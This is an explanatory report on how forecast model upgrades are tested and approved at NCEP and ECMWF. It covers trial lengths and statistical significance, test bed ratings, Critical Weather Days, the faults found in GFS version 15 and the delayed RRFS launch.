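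Forecasts made with WoFS-PHI scored 0.45 points higher on average than those made without it. The gain was 0.30 for hail, 0.41 for wind and 0.74 for tornadoes. It was smaller for experienced National Weather Service forecasters (0.41) than for the combined forecasts of the other participants (0.63). With the tool, forecasts for one to two hours ahead were about as good as forecasts for the next hour made without it. If that held up in normal work, the tool could give forecasters up to an hour more to prepare a warning.

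Most users reported moderate trust in WoFS-PHI, and more of them consulted it at the start of a forecast than later. But they knew they were trying something new and may have paid it more attention than they would in routine work. A few afternoons is also too little time to show whether forecasters would come to trust it too much.

### How much one spring can show

May 2024 was one of the most active Mays on record for severe weather in the United States. On all but five days of the experiment, the Storm Prediction Center's highest forecast risk was at least "enhanced", the third of its five levels. That gave participants far more dangerous storms to study than usual, but most came from large, well-defined weather systems, which are easier to predict.

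The effect on the ratings was large. The average rating of one machine-learning forecast of severe weather six days ahead rose from 3.43 in 2023 to 5.21 in 2024, although its developers had not changed the method. A higher rating than last year's is therefore weak evidence that a tool has improved. Comparing models on the same days is safer, but even those results may not hold from one year to the next. In 2023 a model with a 1 km grid was significantly better than the 3 km HRRR at showing where damaging winds threatened, but in 2024 it had no advantage.

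Small groups are another limit. Clark and colleagues left out the results of three evaluations in 2024 because too few participants had responded. Other exercises at the same test bed are much smaller. The 2024 satellite demonstration had 16 forecasters for five products (NOAA, 2024). The 2025 demonstration had 17 forecasters for three products, along with 18 developers and visiting scientists (NOAA, *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed*, 2025). In groups this small, one or two enthusiasts can noticeably raise an average.

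Developers nevertheless publicise their rankings. NASA GMAO's *GEOS-2km During the 2025 NOAA-HWT Spring Forecast Experiment* (2025) reports that participants rated NASA's storm model the best for forecasts two to three days ahead. The model had come last of four on the second day in 2024, and NASA then retuned how it handles turbulence and storm clouds. In OpenSnow's *StormNet Ranks First, Outperforming Google and Other Models* (2026), the company reports that its own AI model came first in the 2026 experiment for forecasts three to seven days ahead. If rankings help to sell forecasts, developers have a reason to tune their models to participants' tastes, which would make the ratings less useful as an independent check.

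### Stream 1.5

Hurricane forecasters get even fewer cases, because a season may bring only a handful of storms near land. In 2009 NOAA set up what is now the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) to improve forecasts one to five days ahead, especially of hurricanes that strengthen rapidly. *Benchmarking progress towards the HFIP goals* (Williams, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) describes the programme's yearly demonstrations, in which experimental and operational models forecast real storms as they happened. Under an arrangement called Stream 1.5, the programme gave forecasters at the National Hurricane Center selected models in real time before those models were operational.

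A model had to earn its place on past storms first. A team at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) compared the candidates' forecasts with existing guidance before the season began. Nance, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *2012 Stream 1.5 Activities*, give these entry criteria:

| Forecast | Compared with | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Track, from the model alone | The previous year's best models | 3–4% |
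| Track, as part of a consensus | The usual consensus of several models | 3–4% |
| Intensity | Existing guidance on intensity and rapid strengthening | Any improvement |

The threshold for track forecasts was low. If the best models misplaced hurricanes by an average of 100 km two days ahead, a candidate needed an average error of about 96 or 97 km. But a mistaken choice at this stage did less harm than it would have in the operational suite, because forecasters still had their usual models.

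NCAR (2011) acknowledged that its statistical screening combined models differently from the National Hurricane Center and did not assess the effect of adding several Stream 1.5 models to a consensus at once. Two models might each improve the consensus, but adding both might help little more than adding one if they tended to make the same errors.

Inclusion in Stream 1.5 also didn't guarantee that a model would be adopted. Operational models have to run on the computers available, but HFIP says its real-time experiments assume more computing power than NOAA plans to have in the next two to five years. A model could therefore do well in trials with forecasters and still need too much computing power to run every six hours.

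### How many tested tools enter service?

Davidson and Uhart (2016) report in *NOAA Testbeds and Proving Grounds* that in 2014 NOAA's eleven test beds and proving grounds moved into operations nearly a third of the 110 capabilities they had tested. More than half had proved ready for more advanced testing or for delivery to users. The two groups may overlap.

It is hard to say whether a third is a good result, because a test bed that passed everything would not be filtering out poor tools and one that passed almost nothing would be receiving projects too early. The count also covers only one year and counts a minor new chart the same as a whole forecast model. NOAA now lists 13 facilities, two more than in 2014.

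Much of the test bed work depends on research funding, which is separate from the money for daily forecasts. *Advancing Hazardous Weather Prediction in the 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2024) has 30 authors, and NOAA's research office funded 19 of them through an agreement with the University of Oklahoma. If that office's budget were cut, the National Weather Service could still upgrade its models but might have fewer people to organise the blind ratings.

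## How much evidence does a switch need, and who decides?

A parallel run produces thousands of scores, a test bed adds forecasters' opinions, and these seldom all favour the same model. Someone has to decide how much improvement justifies a switch and how much deterioration is acceptable elsewhere. NCEP put much of its answer in writing in 2007, while ECMWF relies more openly on judgement. At both centres, the differences between models are often hard to tell from chance.

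### NCEP's written criteria

NCEP (2007) required developers to test an upgrade on at least six weeks of weather from each of two seasons, summer and winter. These were the main conditions for a global model:

| Aspect | What the candidate had to achieve |
|---|---|
| Large-scale pressure pattern and upper winds | At least as much skill as the incumbent, from 6 hours to 15 days ahead |
| Hurricane tracks, and rainfall over the mainland United States | Performance equivalent to the incumbent's |
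| Secondary variables, such as moisture and stratospheric temperature | Acceptable performance |
| Every other operational field | No substantial degradation |
| Usefulness to forecasters | Subjective evaluation by six national centres |
| Computing | A fit with the available processors, memory and time |
| Maintenance | Code that NCEP staff can understand and modify without excessive difficulty |

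For the pressure pattern, skill meant anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the forecast departures from normal match the observed ones, with 1 being a perfect match. Each national centre judged the forecasts it depended on. The Storm Prediction Center judged those for the first three days, the Climate Prediction Center those for the second week, and the Aviation Weather Center those for flying conditions worldwide. A candidate could win approval even if it needed more computing power than NCEP had, provided its benefits justified the cost, but it then had to wait for the next supercomputer.

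The criteria give no numerical thresholds for "substantial", "equivalent" or "acceptable", and they set no level of statistical significance. When results are uncertain, "at least as skilful" can therefore mean two things. If a candidate passes unless tests show it is worse, a short trial favours the candidate, because a real loss of skill may not show up in time. If the candidate must instead be shown to be better, a short trial favours the incumbent.

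In *Evidence-based decision making as it applies to ensemble prediction system implementations*, Hamill (2016) proposed that a candidate ensemble at NOAA should have to beat a baseline by a statistically significant amount, with the baseline and the measures agreed in advance. Outside reviewers had recommended an evidence-based process in 2015, and Hamill noted that ensembles did not yet have one. An earlier review, recorded in NCEP (2011), found that the developers and the staff who run the models both wanted rigorous testing but disagreed about how to do it.

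In its December 2018 upgrade procedure, NCEP left developers and stakeholders to agree on the measures and past cases for testing each upgrade. This allows different tests for a hurricane model and a wave model. It also gives developers a say in the measures by which others will judge their work.

### Judgement at ECMWF

ECMWF accepts that an upgrade may make some forecasts worse. According to Buizza and colleagues, development would stagnate if every measure had to improve each time. One reason an upgrade can make forecasts worse is that a model contains errors that cancel out. For example, a model might let too much sunlight through clear air but also forecast too much cloud, so its afternoon temperatures are about right. If developers correct only the cloud, the temperatures will become too high. ECMWF may accept such a correction because it makes the model more realistic and exposes the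 remaining error.

Root-mean-square error can also penalise a forecast for being more realistic, as the double penalty shows. The developers of version 15 of NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS) seem to have met this problem. *GDAS/GFS V15.0.0 Upgrades for Q2FY2019* (Yang, 2018), a briefing for the managers who had to approve the upgrade, reported that the new model's errors for winds in the stratosphere were larger than the old model's but similar to those of ECMWF's model. The developers believed that the old model's winds had been too smooth.

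The two centres have also disagreed about whether to combine the scores into one number. The Environmental Modeling Center (EMC) develops most of NCEP's models. *Overview of model development and validation at EMC* (Tallapragada, 2018) described scorecards as insufficient and called for an index of the most important measures. That year, Buizza and colleagues wrote that ECMWF was not considering an index, because an index could skew priorities and hide complicated changes in performance.

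An index does make decisions more consistent, but choosing its weights takes judgement. For example, a candidate might improve forecasts of the pressure pattern by 2% but make hurricane track forecasts 1% worse. Its index would rise by 0.5% with equal weights, but fall by 0.25% if hurricane tracks counted for three-quarters of the index. Managers would still have to decide how much weight to give hurricane tracks, but with an index they would at least do so before seeing the results.

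### How long a comparison has to last

Centres score the incumbent and the candidate on the same days and subtract one model's error from the other's. A difficult day raises both errors, so the differences vary much less than the errors themselves. If a centre instead scored the incumbent one winter and the candidate the next, the difference between the winters could easily exceed the difference between the models.

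The following example is illustrative. Suppose a centre compares two models on 180 consecutive days, and the daily differences, expressed as a percentage of the incumbent's average error, have a standard deviation of 2.5%. If each day were independent, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be

1.96 × 2.5% / √180 ≈ 0.37%

But weather patterns persist. A candidate that handles a stationary area of high pressure well today will probably do so tomorrow, so the second day adds less new evidence than the first. Statisticians measure this persistence by the autocorrelation, ρ, which here is the correlation between one day's difference and the next day's. If the influence of each day fades steadily over the days that follow, n days are worth about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the centre has

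180 × (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 97 effective cases

and the margin grows to 1.96 × 2.5% / √97, or about 0.50%. The same calculation for other trial lengths gives:

| Length of comparison | Paired days | Effective cases | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 42 | 23 | 1.03% |
| Six weeks in each of two seasons | 84 | 45 | 0.73% |
| About six months | 180 | 97 | 0.50% |
| One year | 365 | 197 | 0.35% |

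On these assumptions, NCEP's 2007 minimum of 84 days would be too short to protect users from a small loss of skill. If a candidate were really 0.5% worse, and NCEP rejected only statistically significant losses, the candidate would pass about three times in four. Few users would notice a loss of 0.5%, but several such losses over successive upgrades would add up.

This fits ECMWF's experience that confirming a 0.5% difference can take six months of forecasts, and sometimes longer for a single region. But in the example, a candidate that was truly 0.5% better would reach significance in only about half of 180-day trials. Raising that chance to 80% would require trials of about 364 days.

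A centre can gather a year's evidence in less than a year by running the new model on past weather. For GFS version 15, the developers covered three summers and three winters. Yang counted 2,000 days of forecasts, including some dates that the team had run twice with different versions of the code. The anomaly correlation for the northern hemisphere rose by 0.011 at five days ahead, and the improvement was statistically significant for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

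The developers needed exclusive use of a supercomputer for that much testing, and Yang warned that rerunning more than three years for every upgrade was becoming unsustainable and slowing improvement. Users could therefore lose more from waiting for a better model than they gained from the extra certainty.

### A hundred scores at once

The managers who approve an upgrade usually see a scorecard with many cells. On one type of ECMWF scorecard, darker shading marks a larger difference between the candidate and the incumbent, and a highlighted box marks a statistically significant one.

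At the 5% significance level, two equally good models will appear different in about one test out of 20. A scorecard with 100 independent cells will contain about five false signals, of which two or three will look like losses of skill. The chance of at least one false loss is about 92%. A rule that rejected any candidate with a significant loss anywhere would block almost every upgrade, even if the candidate were as good as the incumbent. Buizza and colleagues point out that even the smallest numerical change to a model can appear to alter its skill.

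One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each cell. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 100 cells must reach the 0.05% level. In the 180-day example, this widens the margin from 0.50% to 0.88%. The correction produces fewer false alarms but misses more real losses. ECMWF also adjusts for the number of comparisons, and Buizza and colleagues describe the choice between these two kinds of mistake as a careful balance.

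Real cells are correlated. A model that places a storm well on day three will often place it well on day four, and good placement improves both the pressure and wind scores. False signals therefore tend to appear in groups, and a block of favourable cells can look like several confirmations when it comes from the same few storms. It is safer to choose a few main scores before the trial, as both NCEP's 2007 criteria and Hamill's proposal require, and to use the other cells to find possible faults to investigate.

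### Choosing what to score against

A longer trial will not correct an error in the reference used to score the forecasts. Centres often score forecasts against their own analysis, which covers the whole globe. If a new version gives more weight to observations, its analysis may move closer to the truth while its forecasts for the next day or two match that analysis less closely. The new version then appears less accurate at short range, although its later forecasts may be better. In such cases ECMWF also checks the forecasts against observations and the current version's analysis.

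Observations can also mislead, because weather stations and balloon launches are concentrated on populated land. During the evaluation of Cycle 45r1, which went live in 2018, comparisons of the new wave forecasts with buoy and satellite data appeared to contradict each other because the buoys sampled only some parts of the ocean. In tests of the ensemble for the same cycle, allowing for errors in balloon measurements could change which version scored better. A result that changes with the reference data is a weak basis for a decision, even if the trial covers many days.

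### Why extremes stay undersampled

If a town has damaging winds on 1% of days, a 180-day trial will include only about two such days. Adding more towns helps less than it seems to, because one storm may hit them all. At ECMWF, a typical parallel run includes few tropical cyclones, so the centre also runs the new model on past years and studies less intense storms of the same kind. Buizza and colleagues describe using less intense storms as a compromise, because they are more common but less like the dangerous ones.

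ECMWF evaluates its forecasts of extremes on all days, including those on which the extreme did not happen. Looking only at days when a disaster occurred would reward exaggeration, because a model that forecast a gale every day would never miss one.

A year of testing can still leave few cases at longer lead times. In the tests of GFS version 15, Yang compared the tracks of storms outside the tropics over one year. The new model had 15,490 cases at the start of the forecasts but only 239 at five days ahead. Its average error was about 9% smaller than the old model's at four days and 24% smaller at five. However, the old model had 281 cases at five days, so the two averages did not cover the same set. If the storms missing from the new model's average were hard to forecast, the comparison overstated its improvement.

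Yang also listed better tropical cyclone track forecasts, up to five days ahead, among the benefits of the new model. The concerns included a National Hurricane Center report that Atlantic track forecasts had become worse for storms that already had winds above 65 knots (about 120 km/h) when the forecast began. An average across all storms can hide this problem if weaker storms outweigh the stronger ones, much as common successes can hide rare failures in tests of frontier AI.

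### From field evaluation to the director's approval

In the American system, an upgrade needs several approvals. Under the 2018 procedure, developers write a project charter 6 to 18 months before the switch, setting out the expected benefits, the risks and the test plan. If the new version needs at least three times as much computing power, a separate committee must also approve it. The developers then freeze the code and invite people inside and outside the National Weather Service to evaluate it. When NCEP lacks the resources to rerun several full seasons, the evaluators can ask it to rerun particular past storms.

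According to the National Weather Service (2020), EMC organises evaluation teams under a written plan, and a website shows graphics from the parallel run. After the field evaluation, EMC collects the results and holds briefings before the case goes to the NCEP director.

The head of the organisation that developed the model gives the first approval, at a meeting of its Change Control Board. The NCEP director then hears a science briefing, in which the developers describe the changes and the evaluators present their own findings. If the director agrees, the code passes to NCEP Central Operations, the office that runs the models. Its programmers look for faults such as memory leaks, test what happens when input data are missing, and can send the code back. After the 30-day stability test, they give a technical briefing and the director decides again, about a week before the switch.

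GFS version 15 had this timetable as of September 2018:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2018 | Developers freeze the code |
| 1 April | EMC's real-time parallel run begins |
| 25 May to 10 September | Developers rerun past seasons |
| 24 September | Field evaluations are due, and the Change Control Board meets |
| 1 October | Director's briefing and hand-off to Central Operations |
| 20 December to 20 January 2019 | 30-day stability test |
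| 24 January | Planned switch |

The developers still changed the model after the freeze. In early tests, the model's hurricanes were too weak, and the developers found that a different method of calculating how wind carries air properties made them stronger. The NCEP director approved the change for the parallel run from 15 August, and the team reran the past hurricane seasons with it. Evaluators later reported that false secondary storms had occasionally appeared since the change. The developers also fixed a bug in the calculation of incoming sunlight, and in September they were still testing a correction for sea and lake temperatures that were too low.

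At the September meeting, Yang listed 13 benefits and eight concerns, two of which also applied to the old model. The others included a tendency to move weather systems too quickly, temperatures that were too low over Alaska, and the worse tracks for Atlantic hurricanes. Yang argued that the benefits greatly outweighed the concerns and asked for approval. Under a strict reading of the 2007 criteria, the hurricane tracks or the Alaskan temperatures might have been enough to refuse approval. NCEP's developers were therefore asking for the same kind of judgement that ECMWF describes, even though NCEP had a longer list of written conditions. The model went live in June 2019, after a pause.

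Under the 2018 procedure, developers also run the scientific tests of their own model. The field evaluators provide a check, but they mostly judge the forecasts and cases they are given. Hamill wanted a standing board of about five experts to make written recommendations to managers, who would still decide. Its members would come from NASA, the US Navy, universities and perhaps foreign weather centres. At least one would come from EMC, because outsiders may not know the system's limitations.

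Outside scientists are well placed to judge forecast skill but less so to judge the other factors that affect an upgrade. Tallapragada's considerations included available resources, the schedule and the requirements of other models that use the output. At ECMWF, the research department chooses the changes, and the forecast department decides whether the finished cycle goes live.

In the United States, NCEP allows a shorter route, which it calls accelerated implementation, when a model fails in service, when the format of incoming data changes, or when senior managers want something in operation as soon as possible. A purely technical upgrade can skip the science review only if the NCEP director's office agrees. The offices involved may also be changing, since NOAA's *Overview of operational models* (2025) sets out a National Weather Service Modeling and Development Center that would combine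 development and the move into operations.

### What users can object to

The 2018 procedure gives stakeholders 30 days to comment on a planned upgrade before the science briefing. Users must also receive at least 30 days' notice before a model's output changes or disappears.

In March 2020, NCEP asked users to accept some later forecasts in return for better ones. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Changes to Product Timeliness* (2020) proposed a new version of the Global Ensemble Forecast System that would deliver its forecast for day 16 about an hour later. Forecasts for day eight would arrive at the same time as before, and those for earlier days would arrive sooner. In tests, the new version extended the range of useful forecasts from 9.8 to 10.4 days and reduced errors in one- to five-day forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity by 30–40%.

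Users had until 14 April, nearly six weeks, to respond. But according to the notice, the upgrade could not go ahead as planned without the delays, and the next opportunity would come in the 2022 or 2023 financial year because NCEP was about to replace its supercomputers. Someone who needed the day-16 forecast early could object, but would be asking everyone else to wait at least a year longer for the improvements.

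The final notice comes later still. For GFS version 16, the National Weather Service's *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to v16* (2021) listed hundreds of changes to files and variables, along with a delay of 8 to 11 minutes in the main output. That delay exceeds the five-minute threshold for the NCEP director's approval in the 2018 procedure. In the updated notice of 18 March, four days before the switch, the Service still promised to consider all comments before deciding whether to proceed. By then the notice was useful mainly to people who had to adapt their software.

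### Critical Weather Days

An approved upgrade can still be too dangerous to install on a particular day. The National Weather Service has had a formal instruction on this since at least January 2006, when it issued the first version of *Critical Weather Day* (2006). When the service declares a Critical Weather Day, it halts model upgrades, changes to main and backup systems, maintenance at data centres, and tests that might disrupt forecasts. Senior officials can make an exception if leaving a system unchanged would be riskier.

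The current thresholds come from the National Weather Service's *Critical Weather Days* (2022), a revision meant to make the criteria more objective. It added a lower level, called enhanced caution, at which most changes can proceed but managers must review the day's planned upgrades each morning.

| Hazard | Enhanced caution | Critical Weather Day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe thunderstorms | Enhanced or moderate risk | Moderate or high risk, with a forecast probability of at least 45% for damaging wind or 15% for tornadoes |
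| Excessive rainfall | Moderate risk | High risk |
| Tropical cyclone | Tropical storm watch or warning | Hurricane, typhoon or storm surge watch or warning |
| Wildfire | Critical risk | Extremely critical risk |

These thresholds are a starting point for discussion and do not trigger a declaration automatically. Regional directors, national centres and other senior staff can request one, and NCEP's Senior Duty Meteorologist makes the final decision. Floods, winter storms and major public events can also qualify for a declaration.

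NOAA's *Critical Weather Day Has Been Declared* (2026) ordered staff to stop all operational changes for 48 hours, from 26 to 28 June 2026, while crews dealt with wildfires in the Southwest. Senior leaders could approve exceptions.

The service made no such declaration on a Tuesday in 2026 when a derecho, a long-lived and destructive windstorm, struck during an outbreak of severe weather. It went ahead with an upgrade of the forecasters' national computer and communications system, the system failed, and severe-weather warnings reached the public late. The duty meteorologist's notice that morning had mentioned flash floods but not severe storms. *Challenges for the NWS*, a BalancedWx article by a former member of the weather service's operations staff, reports that several people familiar with the service's operations asked why managers authorised the upgrade, and calls the question fair.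 It also reports that current employees were unsure whether the service's written instructions still applied during its reorganisation.

The criticism is serious, but this case alone does not show that the duty meteorologist broke the rules. BalancedWx quoted a definition that gives a widespread severe thunderstorm outbreak as an example of a Critical Weather Day, but the 2022 instruction has different wording and higher thresholds. That morning, the Storm Prediction Center forecast an enhanced risk for the Ohio Valley, which by itself would have justified only enhanced caution. Even under enhanced caution, managers should have reviewed the upgrade before it began.

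A lower threshold would have stopped the upgrade, but it would also stop much other work. During the Spring Forecasting Experiment of 2024, freezing every change whenever the forecast reached the enhanced level could have blocked upgrades and repairs on all but five days. Any threshold based on a forecast will also fail on days when the forecast underestimates the storm.

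## What happened when trials found faults or ran late?

When NCEP approved version 15 of the Global Forecast System (GFS) in October 2018, the parallel run had lasted six months and had not yet included a northern winter. By February the new model was forecasting far too much snow, and the National Weather Service stopped the launch. The Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), a new regional model, had a longer and messier trial. Forecasters rated its storm forecasts below those of an older model that NOAA had hoped to retire, and the RRFS launch date changed four times. When the RRFS went live in November 2026, the service switched off several older systems the same day, although users had asked for time to compare them with the new one.

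### Two repairs that made version 15 worse

Version 15 was a larger upgrade than usual. It had a new dynamical core, FV3, the part of the program that solves the equations for how air moves across the grid. NOAA had already chosen FV3 as the foundation for its next generation of models. Version 15 also had a more sophisticated scheme for simulating clouds and precipitation.

EMC tested the candidate model on three years of past weather, from May 2015 to May 2018, and began running it beside the old one on 1 April 2018. During the evaluation that summer, the developers repaired two faults. Snow was not melting properly in warm conditions, so in July they changed how the model passes snow amounts to its land-surface component. In September they corrected its calculation of the sun's angle. Gross (2019), then EMC's director, traced the following winter's problems to these two repairs in *Status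 update on GFSv15 (FV3-based GFS)*.

After the July repair, the model overestimated snowfall in storms close to freezing because it calculated snow from the total precipitation in cold conditions, even if some of it was rain. Suppose 20 mm of precipitation falls in such a storm, and only a quarter of it is frozen when it reaches the ground. At a common snow-to-water ratio of ten to one, the 5 mm of frozen water makes 5 cm of snow, but a model that treats all 20 mm as snow gives 20 cm. The fault does not show in very cold weather, when all the precipitation is frozen.

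The September repair worsened an existing cold bias in the lower atmosphere. The wrong sun angle had apparently been offsetting part of this bias, like the cancelling errors ECMWF's developers sometimes uncover. The colder air then added to the excess snow. EMC found a third fault that autumn, in the data assimilation. A wrong setting for how much moisture air can hold before ice forms was making corrections near the poles much too cold.

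The runs on past weather covered three winters, but most of them could not have tested the correction to the sun's angle, which the developers made only in September, as the evaluation was closing. By the Environmental Modeling Center's dates, the evaluation ended on 10 September, so the evaluators had finished before the corrected model was run on any winter weather. The parallel run caught the snow problem because it continued after the approval.

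On 26 February 2019, the National Weather Service paused the implementation of version 15 of its Global Forecast System (GFS). In *GFS Version 15 Model Implementation Schedule is Paused* (2019), it reported unrealistically large snow depths at temperatures near freezing and a cold bias that had become more prominent since late September. It credited outside users who had examined the parallel output with helping to improve the model. The old GFS was still producing the official forecasts, so the faults did not affect them.

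### One winter to test the corrections

EMC made three changes. It had the model calculate snow from the share of precipitation that was frozen when it reached the ground. It also had the model treat rain, snow, ice and soft hail as each interacting with sunlight and heat according to their own particle sizes. Finally, it updated the faulty ice setting in the data assimilation.

They tested the new version on weather from mid-December 2018 onwards, and on part of the previous hurricane season (26 August to 31 October). In both tests, each forecast supplied the first guess for the next analysis, so errors could build up as they would in service. By 30 March the results were promising, especially for the first four days of the forecast. But the model was still too cold in case studies of a January Arctic outbreak and a February storm in the eastern United States, and it forecast too much snow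 further ahead.

The test of the corrections covered most of one winter and 67 days of a hurricane season, much less than the three years used to test the first version. Two earlier repairs had caused trouble, so another side effect was a real possibility. But repeating all three years would have delayed the model's improvements by months.

NCEP had once planned to finish the 30-day stability test in January, but the test had not started when the pause began. It ran from 3 May to 1 June, too late in the season to reveal much about snow over the United States. The service lifted the pause on 6 May, as Gross (2019) told users the next day in *Upgrade to the GFS to V15.1*. Version 15.1 went live on 12 June, 139 days after the launch date planned the previous September.

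The National Weather Service acknowledged in *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to V15.1* (2019) that the model still had a persistent cold bias, which grew with the length of the forecast, and occasionally predicted too much snow in the medium range. Oddly, the same notice listed near-surface temperature among the areas where skill was equal or better. This may be because the comparison covered three and a half years, most of them before the September repair.

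The service had to choose between two imperfect models. The old GFS sometimes deepened intense tropical cyclones too much and produced several storm centres where there should have been one, and the new model did neither. The new model went live in June, near the start of the Atlantic hurricane season, when its tendency to forecast too much snow mattered least. The service also kept the old model, version 14, running through September, so users could compare the two for more than three months after the switch. But the overlap ended before the next winter, when users would have had most reason to compare the two models' temperature and snow forecasts.

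### A regional model that forecast too many storms

NOAA designed the RRFS to simplify a crowded set of regional models. It covers North America on a 3 km grid and produces a new forecast every hour. Most forecasts extend 18 hours ahead, but four a day extend 84 hours. Its companion, the RRFS Ensemble Forecast System (REFS), combines several forecasts to estimate probabilities. Pyle (2026), in *RRFS/REFS Webinar*, gave the National Weather Service's reasons for retiring the older systems. Several covered the same area at much the same resolution, each needed maintenance, and moving them all to new computers was a serious worry.

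| Older system | Last major upgrade | What happened at the RRFS launch |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Range Ensemble Forecast | October 2015 | Retired |
| North American Mesoscale model (NAM) | 2017 | Retired |
| High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) and the coarser Rapid Refresh | December 2020 | Kept, with no further development |
| High-Resolution Window and High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF) | May 2021 | Retired, except the Window model for Guam |

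The HRRR was the strongest of these models for forecasting thunderstorms, and the original plan was to retire it too. But participants in the 2023 Spring Forecasting Experiment rated the HRRR significantly higher than the RRFS, and in 2024 the gap in the blind ratings was more than a point out of ten. In *Comparing Storm Environments and Forecast Performance*, Potvin, Reames and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with radar on 59 days in May and June 2023. They found that the RRFS produced far too many storms, largely because its storms did not grow into larger systems as real ones often do. For about the first 15 hours, it was also worse than the HRRR at predicting where storms would be.

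The best model overall in that comparison used another dynamical core, the Model for Prediction Across Scales (MPAS). The result contributed to an argument about whether FV3, the core NOAA had adopted for the GFS, was suited to forecasting individual thunderstorms.

The 2023 results are not a clean test of the cores, because the models also differed in their starting data and in how they represented clouds and rain. Potvin and colleagues found that the RRFS had too many storms at the start of its forecasts, before its core had done any forecasting. They found that the HRRR, which does not use FV3, also had too many storms. Some of the team had an interest in the result, since their laboratory was considering MPAS for its own short-range warning system. To isolate the core's effect, developers would have to change the core while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

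NOAA has nevertheless decided to change it. According to Pyle, NOAA plans to reduce the excessively strong storms and heavy rain mainly by moving a later version of the RRFS to MPAS, and hopes to introduce at least part of that system in 2028. The HRRR will stay in use until then. In 2023, the year of the poor ratings, NOAA abandoned its plan to retire the HRRR when the first RRFS was introduced, but Pyle does not say why.

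In its *Webinar Notes* (2026), the National Weather Service answered a user who asked about the loss of an ensemble built from models with different cores. It argued for keeping to one core because each core needs its own specialists and developers make faster progress on a shared one. But the old HREF ensemble benefited from having models that tended to make different mistakes. In the official evaluation, REFS forecasts of many variables were too much alike. If nearly every member puts heavy rain over the same county, forecasters may treat the rain as almost certain when it isn't.

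### What the official evaluation led to

The Environmental Modeling Center's *RRFS/REFS v1.0 OFFICIAL EVALUATION* reports on an evaluation that ran from 14 April to 30 June 2025. The evaluators found the new system about as accurate as the existing storm-scale models for most variables. It forecast the timing and location of dangerous storms well and could identify heavy rain up to three days ahead. But at longer ranges it sometimes forecast storms that started too early or were too strong. It also forecast too much rain in heavy-rain events and exaggerated low cloud and poor visibility, which matter to pilots.

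These results were mixed, but the RRFS did not have to beat the HRRR to be approved, because the HRRR was staying in service. For REFS, the more relevant comparison was with HREF. In blind ratings from the 2026 test bed, the two ensembles' average scores for the first day of the forecast all fell between 5.89 and 6.23 out of 10. Two of the 14 REFS members over the mainland United States are forecasts from the older HRRR.

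The NCEP director heard the results on 8 August 2025, and EMC handed over the code on 16 December. At some point after the August briefing, the developers corrected two problems that the evaluation revealed. The Great Salt Lake and other western lakes were too large in the model, and its dew points were too high in very dry places. The dew point measures moisture, so overestimating it can make the wildfire danger look lower than it is. Pyle said the team was "leveraging implementation delays" to make the corrections, which suggests that the delays had other causes.

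The dew-point correction looks less risky than the post-evaluation repairs that caused the trouble with GFS version 15. The developers changed the formula for calculating the reported value, which need not affect the forecast of the storms themselves. Pyle's example of the improvement is weak evidence, though, because it compares a 12-hour forecast using the old formula with a 6-hour forecast using the new one, and the shorter forecast would probably have been more accurate anyway.

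### Why the launch moved from August to November

In December 2025 EMC expected the RRFS to go live around April 2026. The first formal notice, the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026), set the date at 31 August. It also scheduled a feed of test data from 9 June so that users could prepare their software.

| Change of plan | Test feed starts | Launch | Days between | Reason for the change |
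|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 9 June | 31 August | 83 | First formal date |
| 2 June | 7 July | 31 August | 55 | None stated |
| 6 July | 11 August | 6 October | 56 | Users wanted enough time to test |
| Later change | 12 August (actual) | 14 October | 63 | Unclear |
| Final change | 12 August (actual) | 3 November | 83 | Unclear |

On 2 June the National Weather Service delayed the test feed but kept the launch date, which cut users' preparation time by four weeks. At a public webinar on 25 June, a user said a second delay to the feed seemed likely and asked whether the launch would move as well. The service postponed both on 6 July. Its published answers from the webinar attribute the change to users' feedback, which does not explain why the feed was late.

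In the Windy forum thread *Upcoming US Model Changes*, TheRadarGuy recorded the feed's arrival on 12 August and the two later postponements, but gave no reasons for the postponements. AWS's *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)* also lists the intermediate date of 14 October. Bad weather probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Under the service's rule, a Critical Weather Day or other significant weather would have moved the launch to the next suitable weekday, but the final postponement alone lasted 20 days. With the delays, users got the 83 days they had originally been promised.

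The webinar also led the service to add output for the whole of North America, which users wanted. The service had considered this output too large to distribute at full resolution, so it used a coarser 13 km grid. It also agreed to copy the test files to a cloud service that many users already relied on. On 24 August the National Weather Service added more files to the feed, including forecasts for individual weather stations.

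The RRFS went live on 3 November. In its announcement two days later, NOAA said the model forecasts up to seven days ahead, but the limit in the service's notices is 84 hours, or three and a half days. Someone may have counted half-days as days, since 84 hours is seven half-days.

### Switching off the old models the same day

After the GFS upgrade in 2019, users could still consult the previous version for several months. The National Weather Service's *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026) scheduled the retirement of those systems for the same day as the RRFS launch, so users had no such overlap.

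At the June webinar, users questioned this plan. One argued that forecasters had learned over decades to allow for the NAM's flaws, and needed at least one season of storms and snow with both models side by side. The request is reasonable, because a forecaster who knows that a model is usually two degrees too cold in a certain valley can correct for it. A new model may be more accurate on average, but the same forecaster will do worse with it until they learn its typical errors.

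The National Weather Service replied that it lacked the computing power and bandwidth to run and distribute both sets of models. It added that early RRFS data had been available for more than a year. It had also published the proposed retirements in 2025, so they did not come as a surprise.

The claim about computing needs some qualification, because NOAA was able to run both systems for nearly 12 weeks. The older models stayed in service while RRFS test data was available, from 12 August to 3 November. Continuing through the winter would have been a larger commitment, and the test feed did not reach everyone. Unidata, which supplies weather data to universities, would receive no RRFS output on its network until launch day, according to a reply on its mailing list, *RRFS/REFS Data* (Sean, 2026). The weather service told another user that it had already allocated the computing power that retiring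 the older models would free, so keeping them longer would have delayed whatever NOAA planned to run instead.

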